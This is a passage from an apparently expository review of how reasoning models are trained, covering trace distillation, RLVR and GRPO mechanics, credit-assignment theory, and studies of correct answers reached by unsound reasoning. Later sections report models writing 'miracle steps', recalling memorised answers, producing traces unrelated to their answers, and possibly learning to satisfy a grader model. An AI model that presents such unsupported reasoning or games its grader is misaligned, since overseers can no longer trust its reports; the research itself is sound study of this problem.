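The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they solved as many mazes as the others or more. Reinforcement learning afterwards didn't change this. On mazes without loops, it raised the swapped-trace model to 99.5 per cent and the matching-trace model to 89.6 per cent. So the results of the addition experiments with scratchpads don't generalise to every task. In those experiments, the written digits had an obvious use in the next step, but irrelevant traces worked just as well for the mazes.

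An irrelevant trace can't teach a method for the maze it accompanies, so the gain over solutions alone must have another source. Writing the trace may give the model time to compute the path internally, or the extra text may make training easier in some other way. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these. Valmeekam and colleagues think the gain depends on consistency. In a smaller training set, accuracy fell when they swapped some of the traces, but recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100 per cent.

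Consistency might also reconcile the maze results with those of Li and colleagues, where steps from other problems did serious damage. A swapped A\* trace is still an orderly search, whereas Li and colleagues mixed steps from many traces, which left the text with no order. They also used a model that already solved most of the problems and could lose that ability, while the maze models were trained from scratch. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results from fine-tuning the pre-trained Qwen3-8B, but the task was again narrow, with a rigid format.

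Other evidence suggests that correct intermediate values matter most. For *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 449 university exam and homework problems and split the instructors' solutions into short sub-questions with answers, usually about 11 per problem. On the problems that Gemini 3 Flash failed, it answered the next sub-question correctly about 80 to 90 per cent of the time when the prompt contained all the earlier steps, so it could carry out most individual steps. Listing the sub-questions alone helped it less than listing them with their answers. A single sub-question with its answer helped nearly as much as a long series without answers, and the answers made the most difference in the middle of a solution.

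This experiment tested prompting, and no model was trained on the intermediate values. A correct value in the prompt solves part of that particular problem, but in training the student has to learn something it can use on other problems, where the values will be different. A trace with wrong numbers may still show when to split a problem into cases or check a result. Gao and colleagues suggest supervising intermediate values during training, but their experiment doesn't show whether that would help.

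### How many traces does a model need?

A small number of traces can change how a large model works. Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B scored 17.1 per cent on their 256 problems after training on 20 traces from QwQ, and 19.3 per cent after training on 50. A specialised mathematics model with 72 billion parameters scored 11.7 per cent. Twenty examples can't contain much mathematics, so they must mostly have changed how the model used what it had learned in pre-training. The same data didn't help models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

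In these experiments, the source of the traces mattered more than careful selection. Du and colleagues varied the difficulty and variety of the problems and the length and correctness of QwQ's solutions, and every version worked. But thousands of solutions from a model not trained for long reasoning didn't work, even after another round of editing to insert checks and mistakes.

Larger training sets improve performance further, but with diminishing returns. The next table combines Li and colleagues' results with DeepSeek's. Both groups fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-32B on responses from DeepSeek-R1.

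| Responses from R1 | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH, 500 problems (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 84.8 | 48.9 |
| 17,000 | 56.7 | 90.8 | 57.0 |
| 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 |

The first 17,000 responses added 40 points on the AIME, and the next 783,000 added about 16. This comparison is rough because the two groups started from different versions of the model and may have used different programming problems. In Li and colleagues' experiments, going from 7,000 to 17,000 of QwQ's traces made almost no difference to scores, while scores kept rising slowly as they added R1's traces up to 64,000. They also got most of the benefit by changing less than 5 per cent of the model's parameters, which suggests that the traces changed how the model approaches problems more than its knowledge.

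Smaller student models appear to need larger sets of traces. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' reruns, OpenThinker, trained on about 114,000 traces, gained more on both AIME exams than s1.1, trained on about 1,000 selected traces.

A large collection can also supply knowledge that a few demonstrations can't. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) introduces a dataset of 380,000 proof records from 2,118 textbooks. Training on it improved results on both public benchmarks and new ones based on the books. These are polished proofs of the kind that Frieder and colleagues criticise, but the dataset keeps the order of topics and records which results depend on which. Both that order and a wider range of books improved the results, so the gain didn't come from size alone.

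## When does reinforcement learning from final answers work?

Most of the traces in these experiments came from people, textbooks or stronger models, not from the student model itself. In RLVR, the model writes its own traces, and the dataset only has to supply questions with answers that a program can check. If this works well, a dataset loses little by leaving the traces out.

### Training without any traces

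The best-known test is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped SFT because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between a pair of markers. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer (or a program that passed its tests) and to using the markers, and it did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

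Training ran for 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and a majority vote of 16 attempts reached 86.7 per cent. The paper's first version reported 71.0 per cent instead of 77.9, and early accounts such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeat the lower figure.

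R1-Zero's responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model began to check its work and try alternative methods, although nobody had fine-tuned it on examples of this. Accuracy and length both jumped after update 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of readable traces before reinforcement learning and added more SFT later. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same AIME, only two points more than R1-Zero. On its visual puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize measured 14 per cent for R1-Zero and 15 per cent for R1. The added traces made R1 more readable but barely more accurate on these two tests.

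However, R1-Zero started from a very strong model. DeepSeek found that a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, scored far lower on the AIME when trained with reinforcement learning alone than when trained to imitate R1.

Newer recipes combine the two methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics, programming or following instructions. Each expert goes through SFT on high-quality examples from its field, then reinforcement learning with rewards that match the field's criteria for success. A single model then learns from all the experts by on-policy distillation, in which it writes its own responses and adjusts its token probabilities towards the experts'. Reinforcement learning is still central, but it comes between two stages that use much richer data than final answers.

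### From scores to updates

R1-Zero and the DeepSeek-V4 experts both learned through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. The critic is typically as large as the model itself. GRPO compares rollouts with each other instead, which roughly halves the memory and computation for training, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). It works as follows:

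1. Sample a group of rollouts on the same question.
2. Score each one, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. Make the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages more probable, and those of rollouts with negative advantages less probable.

The earlier example of a wrong answer key uses the formula in steps 3 and 4. When scores are 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the group succeeded, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

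| Successes in a group of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones thus have a strong effect. In the example of simplifying 16/64, an exact-match scorer accepted six of eight rollouts. Each of the six received +0.58, including the one that cancelled the sixes, and the two that stopped at 4/16 each received −1.73.

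GRPO also limits how far the model can move. The quantity it tries to make large is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(w_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D\Big]$$

Here $G$ is the size of the group, $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$, and $w_i$ is the rollout's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model sampled it. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a successful rollout stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20 per cent. The term $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek used a small penalty for R1-Zero ($\beta$ = 0.001) and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 updates.

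### Questions that produce no signal

If every rollout in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero, so the question contributes nothing to learning. On a question with a pass rate of 1 per cent, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains no success is $0.99^8$, or about 92 per cent. The next table shows how often a group contains both successes and failures.

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 (%) | Groups of 16 (%) | Groups of 64 (%) |
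|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| 1% | 7.7 | 14.9 | 47.4 |
| 10% | 57.0 | 81.5 | 99.9 |
| 50% | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The figures are the same for pass rates of 99 per cent and 1 per cent, because a question that the model nearly always solves is also of little use. The table helps to explain why R1-Zero could start learning without demonstrations. Its average pass rate on the AIME before training was 15.6 per cent. On a question with that pass rate, 93 per cent of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success.

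*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that one large model specialised in knowledge work failed all 32 attempts on 9.3 per cent of its prompts at the start of training, but on only 1.9 per cent by the end. Its average success rate rose from 73.3 to 89.3 per cent over the same period. A question with no successes at first can therefore become useful later, as the model improves by training on other questions.

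A developer can also replace any group whose rollouts all get the same score by sampling another question. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) does this for its main method but not for its pass-or-fail baseline, because the baseline was meant to show learning stall, and replacement would hide that. Replacement keeps each update productive, but the hardest questions still contribute nothing. *VeriGate* (2026) still uses those questions by switching to scores for individual steps when every rollout fails. Other methods show the model part of a worked solution.

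Partial credit is a simpler option. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* compares three rewards for a model with fewer than a billion parameters that searches for answers to general questions. Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results with all three random seeds, even when the test scored exact matches. The best reward gave credit for each word that the model's answer shared with the reference answer. Partial credit lets GRPO distinguish between rollouts when none is fully right, which may be why it helped such a weak model.

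Even when a group does contain a success, each score carries little information. For a pass rate of $p$, the most that a single pass-or-fail score can carry, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A right-or-wrong score carries 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50 per cent but only 0.08 bits at 1 per cent. In SFT, a single token that the model predicted with probability 0.05 carries 4.3 bits, as much as 53 scores at the 1 per cent pass rate. Some of the information in a trace isn't useful, since it reflects only the writer's choice of words. Still, all 5.3 million answer checks in R1-Zero's training could have supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes.

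### Which steps get the credit?

A correct final answer doesn't show which steps led to it. *A Brief Overview* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a rollout contains a useless detour but still reaches the correct answer, the update makes the detour more probable too. Learning can still work because the model generates many rollouts, and useful steps should appear more often in the successful ones than in the failed ones.

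Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, turn this idea into a theory. They treat a trace as a fixed number $S$ of choices. At each step, the model picks one of several skills that it already has, and training changes only how often it picks each one. For any choice, they define the task-advantage ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{the model makes this choice})}{\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{the model makes another choice})}$$

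They prove that training on successful rollouts makes a choice more probable on average if $\rho$ is above 1 and less probable if it is below 1. Suppose a model makes a certain choice in half of its rollouts, and succeeds 30 per cent of the time when it does and 20 per cent when it doesn't. Then $\rho$, the ratio of these two success rates, is 1.5. The choice appears in 50 per cent of all rollouts but in 60 per cent of the successful ones, so training on the successes makes it more common.

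Long addition, which Barzilai and colleagues use to illustrate a computation made of small steps, shows how a useful ratio can arise. Suppose a model adding a column of digits can either include the carry from the previous column or ignore it. For 21 + 57, both methods give 78, because there is nothing to carry. For 29 + 57, including the carry gives the correct answer, 86, and ignoring it gives 76. With random digits, a column receives a carry about half the time, so ignoring the carry in one column roughly halves the chance of a correct answer. The ratio for including it is therefore about 2 for every column, however long the numbers are.

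Barzilai and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If each wrong choice multiplies the chance of success by some factor below 1, the right choice has an advantage at every step that needn't shrink as the trace gets longer. The number of updates needed then grows roughly as $S^2$, so a trace twice as long needs about four times as many.

Parity has no such advantage. In Barzilai and colleagues' version, the model reads a string one bit at a time and chooses whether to count each bit or ignore it. As before, a nearly correct set of positions does no better than a coin toss, so a correct choice improves the chance of success only if all the others are correct too. For a model that starts by choosing at random on $d$ bits, the ratio is

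$$\rho = 1 + \frac{1}{2^{d-1}}$$

With eight bits, a correct choice raises the chance of success from 50 to about 50.4 per cent. With 50 bits, the gain is less than one part in a trillion. Half of the rollouts earn a reward, and each score carries nearly one bit of information, the maximum possible. But the scores barely depend on the individual choices, so the learner can't tell which ones to repeat.

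The ratio also depends on the model. In a small example from the same paper, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1, 1 is always correct. Writing 2, 2 is correct only when the prompt is 1, and any other response is wrong. Let $p$ be the model's probability of writing a 1 at each step. If it starts with a 1, it succeeds when the second digit is also 1, which has probability $p$. If it starts with a 2, it succeeds with probability $(1-p)/2$. The ratio for starting with a 1 is

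$$\rho = \frac{2p}{1-p}$$

which is above 1 only if $p$ is more than one third. A model that starts at $p = 0.4$ will learn the method that always works. One that starts at 0.25 will learn to write 2, 2 and stay at 50 per cent accuracy, although it was capable of the better method all along. The reward is accurate in both cases.

Barzilai and colleagues argue that realistic reasoning problems resemble addition more than parity, because a wrong step usually makes a correct answer less likely and language models can often recover from mistakes. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the ratio in a real language model. Their theory also assumes that the model already has every skill it needs.

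### Would step labels need fewer examples?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) are more optimistic about outcome supervision. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, they compare two learners that work from a fixed set of recorded attempts, each $H$ steps long. One sees a reward for every step, and the other sees only the total. They prove that the second learner needs more attempts than the first by at most a factor polynomial in $H$.

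Their method recovers the missing step rewards from the totals. If steps A and B together earn 2 points, and A and C together earn 1, then B must be worth one point more than C. The learner fits a reward function whose sums match the recorded totals, uses it to fill in a reward for each step, and then runs any algorithm designed for process supervision. With $n$ recorded attempts, the error in estimating how good a way of acting is grows at most in proportion to

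$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the chance of failure. The coefficient $C$ measures how well the data cover the choices that the learner might want to make. Suppose an attempt consists of 20 choices between two options, and the recorded attempts chose at random. Each option at each step appears in half of the data, so $C$ is 2. Any particular sequence of 20 choices appears only about once in a million attempts. Researchers had expected a learner with only totals to need good coverage of whole sequences, but Jia and colleagues show that coverage of single choices is enough.

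They conclude that any observed advantage of process supervision probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes. They also show that a learner can create good step rewards from outcomes if it can sample new rollouts. The best reward is how much a step changes the chance of success. Rewarding the chance of success after the step, a common estimate of its value, can give worse results.

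Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how many attempts a learner needs when it sees only the total reward for each one. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward on a task with $H$ steps, it needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, and no method can do better. The known lower limit with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. For 20 steps, these rates differ by a factor of 20. But step rewards also require 20 labels per attempt instead of one, so at these rates both kinds of supervision need about the same number of labels.

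Ren and Xie prove that when success requires every step to be right, a learner can need on the order of $2^H$ attempts, even if the data cover every single choice well. For example, if the data are random attempts at a combination lock with $H$ binary digits, almost all of them fail, and a failure doesn't show which digits were wrong. If every digit were labeled as right or wrong, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination. Without those labels, Ren and Xie's bound requires more than 260,000 attempts for 20 digits, and about 280 trillion for 50, before the learner can expect to do reasonably well.

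| Result | How the final score depends on the steps | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Sum of step rewards | A number of attempts polynomial in $H$ |
| Ren and Xie | Sum of step rewards | About $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts |
| Ren and Xie | 1 only if every step is right | Up to about $2^H$ attempts |
| Barzilai and colleagues | Each wrong step lowers the chance of success | About $S^2$ updates |
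| Barzilai and colleagues, parity | Any wrong step leaves a 50 per cent chance | Exponentially many updates |

These results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Jia and colleagues assume that the score is a sum, whereas a mathematics answer is often closer to a combination lock, since one uncorrected mistake can make it wrong. One can turn the lock's score into a sum by recording at each step whether all the digits so far are right and giving the whole reward at the end. But the data must then include attempts that reach the last step with every earlier digit right, and random attempts almost never do, so the assumption about coverage fails even though the score is now a sum. The same problem arises with language models, because each step depends on the whole text so far.

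Jia and colleagues also measure only how many examples the learner needs, and let it search through every candidate reward function, however much computation that takes. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the failure on parity, where the obstacle is computation rather than a shortage of examples.

The $S^2$ result also leaves out failed attempts. In Barzilai and colleagues' procedure, the model retries each question until it succeeds, and the theorem counts only the updates that follow. Suppose the model adding long numbers starts by including the carry half the time. It gets each column right about three quarters of the time, so it solves about 10 per cent of sums with eight columns, but fewer than one in a million with 50. Training would credit the right steps in both cases, but with 50 columns a group of eight attempts would almost never contain a success.

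Reinforcement learning from final answers needs far fewer attempts when the starting model is good. A model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time solves it about once in a million attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts, which is enough for GRPO. The model also learns from its own attempts, which get better as it improves, unlike the examples in a fixed dataset.

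### Rare demonstrations in pre-training

The starting model's ability comes from pre-training, and pre-training data can contain step-by-step traces. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues tested how many traces a model needs in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025). They trained small transformers from scratch to find the parity of a string of bits. Some training examples listed the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer.

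When a quarter of the examples for 50-bit strings included the steps, the transformer learned to write long, correct responses about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it wrote short responses that were no better than guesses. If the software always picked the most probable token, the transformer gave short responses and stayed at 50 per cent accuracy, even after nearly 13 million examples. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then raised accuracy to 100 per cent after relatively few further examples, and the responses grew to full length.

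The mechanism is simple to calculate. Out of 100 rollouts, 25 are long and correct. Of the 75 short ones, about half are correct by luck. The long responses therefore make up 25 of roughly 62 successes, or 40 per cent. If the model trains on the successes, 40 per cent of its next rollouts will be long. In general, the share of long responses goes from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

which doubles the odds of a long response in every round. In Barzilai and colleagues' terms, the choice to write out the steps has a ratio of 2, because it raises the chance of success from one half to 1. Once the share passes one third, a long response becomes the model's most probable one. Starting from just 1 per cent, this takes six rounds.

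Tsilivis and colleagues prove for a simplified model that the whole training process is efficient unless long demonstrations are exponentially rare. Their proof uses a reward that checks every step of a long response, which an answer-only dataset cannot provide. In their experiments with transformers, rewarding the final answer also worked, although one algorithm that learned only from successes became unstable when sampling was very random.

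Reinforcement learning could only increase the use of a method that the model had already learned. When the researchers started it too early in pre-training, responses got longer but sometimes not more accurate. They found the same limit when they trained transformers to multiply. For five-digit numbers, with the working shown in a quarter of the examples, accuracy was close to zero before reinforcement learning and improved rapidly once it began. For seven-digit numbers, with the working shown in a tenth of the examples, the transformers didn't learn the method during pre-training in any of three runs, and reinforcement learning failed too.

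Another experiment used Llama 3.2 3B, a pre-trained language model, and the GSM8K word problems. The researchers kept the worked solution in only 5 per cent of the training examples and left just the answer in the others. SFT on this mixture produced a less accurate model than SFT with all the solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly closed the gap, even after a single pass of SFT through the mixture, and then raised accuracy further. By the end, the model's responses no longer resembled the training solutions, so the later gains probably drew on its pre-training. The researchers believe that the Llama models had already trained heavily on MATH, which makes similar experiments on that dataset harder to interpret.

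R1-Zero may have benefited from demonstrations in the same way. According to the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the web pages in V3-Base's training data could have included text written by OpenAI's or other models. The questions used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning came without traces, but the model may already have seen many traces in that earlier data.

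## How often does a correct answer hide wrong reasoning?

An answer-only reward gives a false positive, meaning a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning, the same score as a careful derivation. Someone has to read the traces to find out how common false positives are, and every published rate depends on how strict the readers were.

### Six kinds of false positive

In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues examined a version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They sampled four responses to each of 170 questions from four mathematics benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of faults. Four PhD students then read the responses and sorted the false positives, which had correct answers but wrong reasoning, into six types.

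| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests a rule for n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares it true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, then writes x = 73 on the next line | 21 |
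| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is another numerical coincidence.

These faults aren't equally serious. Many teachers would take off one mark for the missing check on x, but a miracle step contains no argument to mark. People who judged 403 of the model's correct answers found unsound reasoning in 152 of them (38 per cent). The most common fault is also one of the mildest, so more lenient readers would report a lower rate.

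### Recalled answers

In a miracle step, the right answer must have come from somewhere other than the written derivation. Mang and colleagues looked for the source by making the model answer without reasoning. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each token, to list the model's 64 most likely answers.

Depending on the benchmark, the list included the right answer for 33 to 73 per cent of the problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different blind guesses would include the right one only 6.4 per cent of the time. The list included the right answer for 83 per cent of the problems where the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63 per cent for the other types of false positive.

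The researchers think that the model probably saw some of these questions in pre-training and can recall the answer but not the derivation. When its derivation fails, it gives the remembered number anyway, and an answer-only reward makes this more likely. The evidence for this is only a correlation. For one question whose answer was 809, the list also included 807, 808 and 810, which suggests that the model had a rough idea of the answer rather than an exact memory.

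Much stronger models produce false positives too. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They asked four leading models from 2025 each question once, and people checked the reasoning.

| Model | Correct answers | Of these, unsound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
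| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These rates don't apply to ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that provoke wrong reasoning behind correct answers. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, since the model often left out steps that the readers needed to see. Some errors were gaps in rigour. For example, in a geometry problem with four named points on a line, every model overlooked that the points could be in a different order.

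### Lucky guesses in multiple-choice training

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by chance, without remembering the answer. With five options, a random guess is right a fifth of the time. GRPO gives correct answers the most weight when they are rare, so a single correct answer in 32 attempts gets an advantage of 5.6, even though random guessing would produce about six.

Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, call a question solvable if the model's true success rate on it is better than chance. They estimate the probability of this from the number of correct attempts, then multiply the advantage by it. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the unadjusted advantage of a correct answer is just the share of attempts that failed. For 32 attempts at a five-option question,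 their formula gives these values:

| Correct attempts | Advantage of each | Probability that the question is solvable | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

The strongest updates now come from questions that the model gets right about a third of the time. This fits another of their experiments, in which they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on correct traces from questions of one difficulty at a time. Traces from questions of intermediate difficulty improved it most.

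The adjustment helped reinforcement learning only modestly. A small Llama 3 model was trained on algebra questions, and another model judged the reasoning behind its correct answers. With the adjustment, 65.0 per cent of those answers had sound reasoning, compared with 63.7 per cent without it. On a multiple-choice version of MATH, the figures were 50.0 per cent with the adjustment and 46.3 per cent without it.

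Developers can also change the questions so that flawed reasoning leads to the right choice less often. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that 24.1 per cent of responses combined flawed reasoning with the right choice when questions had two options, compared with 9.5 per cent when they had ten. The choice of wrong options also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.2 per cent after training on two-option questions that used the wrong option it had chosen most often, and 49.4 per cent after training on questions that used the one it had chosen least often.

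Their method therefore replaces the wrong option that the model is least likely to choose with a new one that it is more likely to choose. On medical questions, this cut the rate of correct answers reached through wrong reasoning from 26.0 to 11.0 per cent. Llama averaged 51.9 per cent on five medical tests after training on the revised questions, 49.5 after training on the originals, and 50.5 after training on the same questions with the options removed. Weak wrong options may partly explain why training on multiple-choice questions did so badly in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment.

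### Does rewarding answers make reasoning worse?

Training on final answers doesn't necessarily make false positives more common. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove this for large groups of rollouts under GRPO. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the same chance for unsound reasoning, and $p$ the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. The average advantages are

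$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{unsound}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. This is Barzilai and colleagues' condition applied to whole traces: sound reasoning becomes more common as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

If $p$ is 0.3, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the average advantage is +1.00 for sound rollouts and −0.43 for unsound ones. But an unsound rollout that succeeds still gets +1.20, the same as any other success. The theorem is about averages, so training can still reinforce a particular shortcut that usually works. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a model has learned such shortcuts in pre-training.

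In their own experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, an open RLVR recipe, and used a judge model to assess the reasoning. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the earliest updates. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. For Schumann and Riezler's model, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of correct answers with sound reasoning from 47.0 to 63.7 per cent on algebra questions but hardly changed it on MATH (45.7 to 46.3).

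In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads pictures as well as text, and tested its reasoning about images on five benchmarks. Its average accuracy rose from 49.0 to 53.6 per cent, but only from 47.3 to 47.4 per cent when they excluded correct answers that the model's own trace didn't support. These unsupported answers rose from 3.5 per cent of correct answers before training to 11.6 per cent afterwards. In one, the trace arrives at −11 but the final answer is 10, which is correct. Among all answers, right or wrong, the rate of inconsistency between trace and answer rose from 6 per cent at training step 60 to 19 per cent at step 140.

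This test is looser than the one for mathematics because a trace with a serious error can pass if its conclusion matches the answer, so the real rate of unsound reasoning was probably higher. The trend may differ because a model can sometimes get the answer directly from the picture, in which case careful reasoning adds little to its chance of success and $\alpha$ is barely larger than $\beta$.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well

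Mang and colleagues tried to remove false positives by grading the whole solution. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point rubric that any valid method could satisfy. A rubric might give points for checking that a denominator isn't zero, or for proving a pattern instead of only testing a few cases. Gemini then scored sample solutions against the rubrics, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce its scores. The smaller model supplied the reward in place of the answer check, but 17.6 per cent of the solutions it gave full marks were false positives.

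Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with each of two rewards on about 9,000 problems, then gave both trained models many attempts at the 2024 AIME. Pass@1024 is the share of problems that a model answers correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. The verified version of this measure also requires Gemini to accept the reasoning.

| Reward | Pass@1024 | Verified Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 57.9% | 26.7% |
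| Rubric score | 83.9% | 62.6% |

The rubric reward therefore helped the model reach more correct answers as well as write better arguments. In a wider sample of responses, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the traces were longer and gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

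Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples and judged the results, so the rubric-trained model might simply have learned to produce solutions that Gemini accepts. The human labels give some evidence against this, because Gemini wrongly rejected about one sound solution in six at nearly the same rate for both models. But the improvement was smaller when humans judged the solutions. The number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, while the unsound share of correct answers fell only from 38 to 33 per cent. Verified Pass@1024 can rise much faster than this because one sound solution in 1,024 attempts is enough to count a problem as solved. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the rubrics from that of using a strong model as the grader.

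Jia, Zhang and Jiang kept the answer check but added a judge model that reads all the correct rollouts on a question together and ranks them by the quality of their reasoning. The ranking shifts reward from weaker correct rollouts to better ones, and wrong answers still get nothing. Accuracy rose to 55.9 per cent, and to 54.7 per cent without the inconsistent answers. When the judge assessed each rollout separately, the figures were 53.8 and 52.3 per cent. The judge couldn't see the images, so it could check the argument but not whether the model had read the image correctly.

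### Answers that don't depend on the trace

A trace can be free of errors and still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures whether the trace influenced the answer separately from correctness.

Their first measure, causal importance, is how much the answer depends on the trace. They cut the trace off after each token $k$, force the model to answer, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to its eventual answer. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after the full trace:

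$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. If the model assigns its answer a probability of 95 per cent before it starts to reason and the probability stays there, CIR is 0. If the probability is 10 per cent for the first four-fifths of the trace and 95 per cent after that, CIR is 0.34.

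The other measure, sufficiency, is whether a reader could get the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. A 0 clearly indicates that the trace is too vague to check, but a 1 is weak evidence because both attempts could be wrong or steps could be missing.

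Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B by RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and exercises. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry, the traces contained equations that led to the answer. In a task about rotating and cropping grids of numbers, the model's answers improved while its traces shrank to vague plans.

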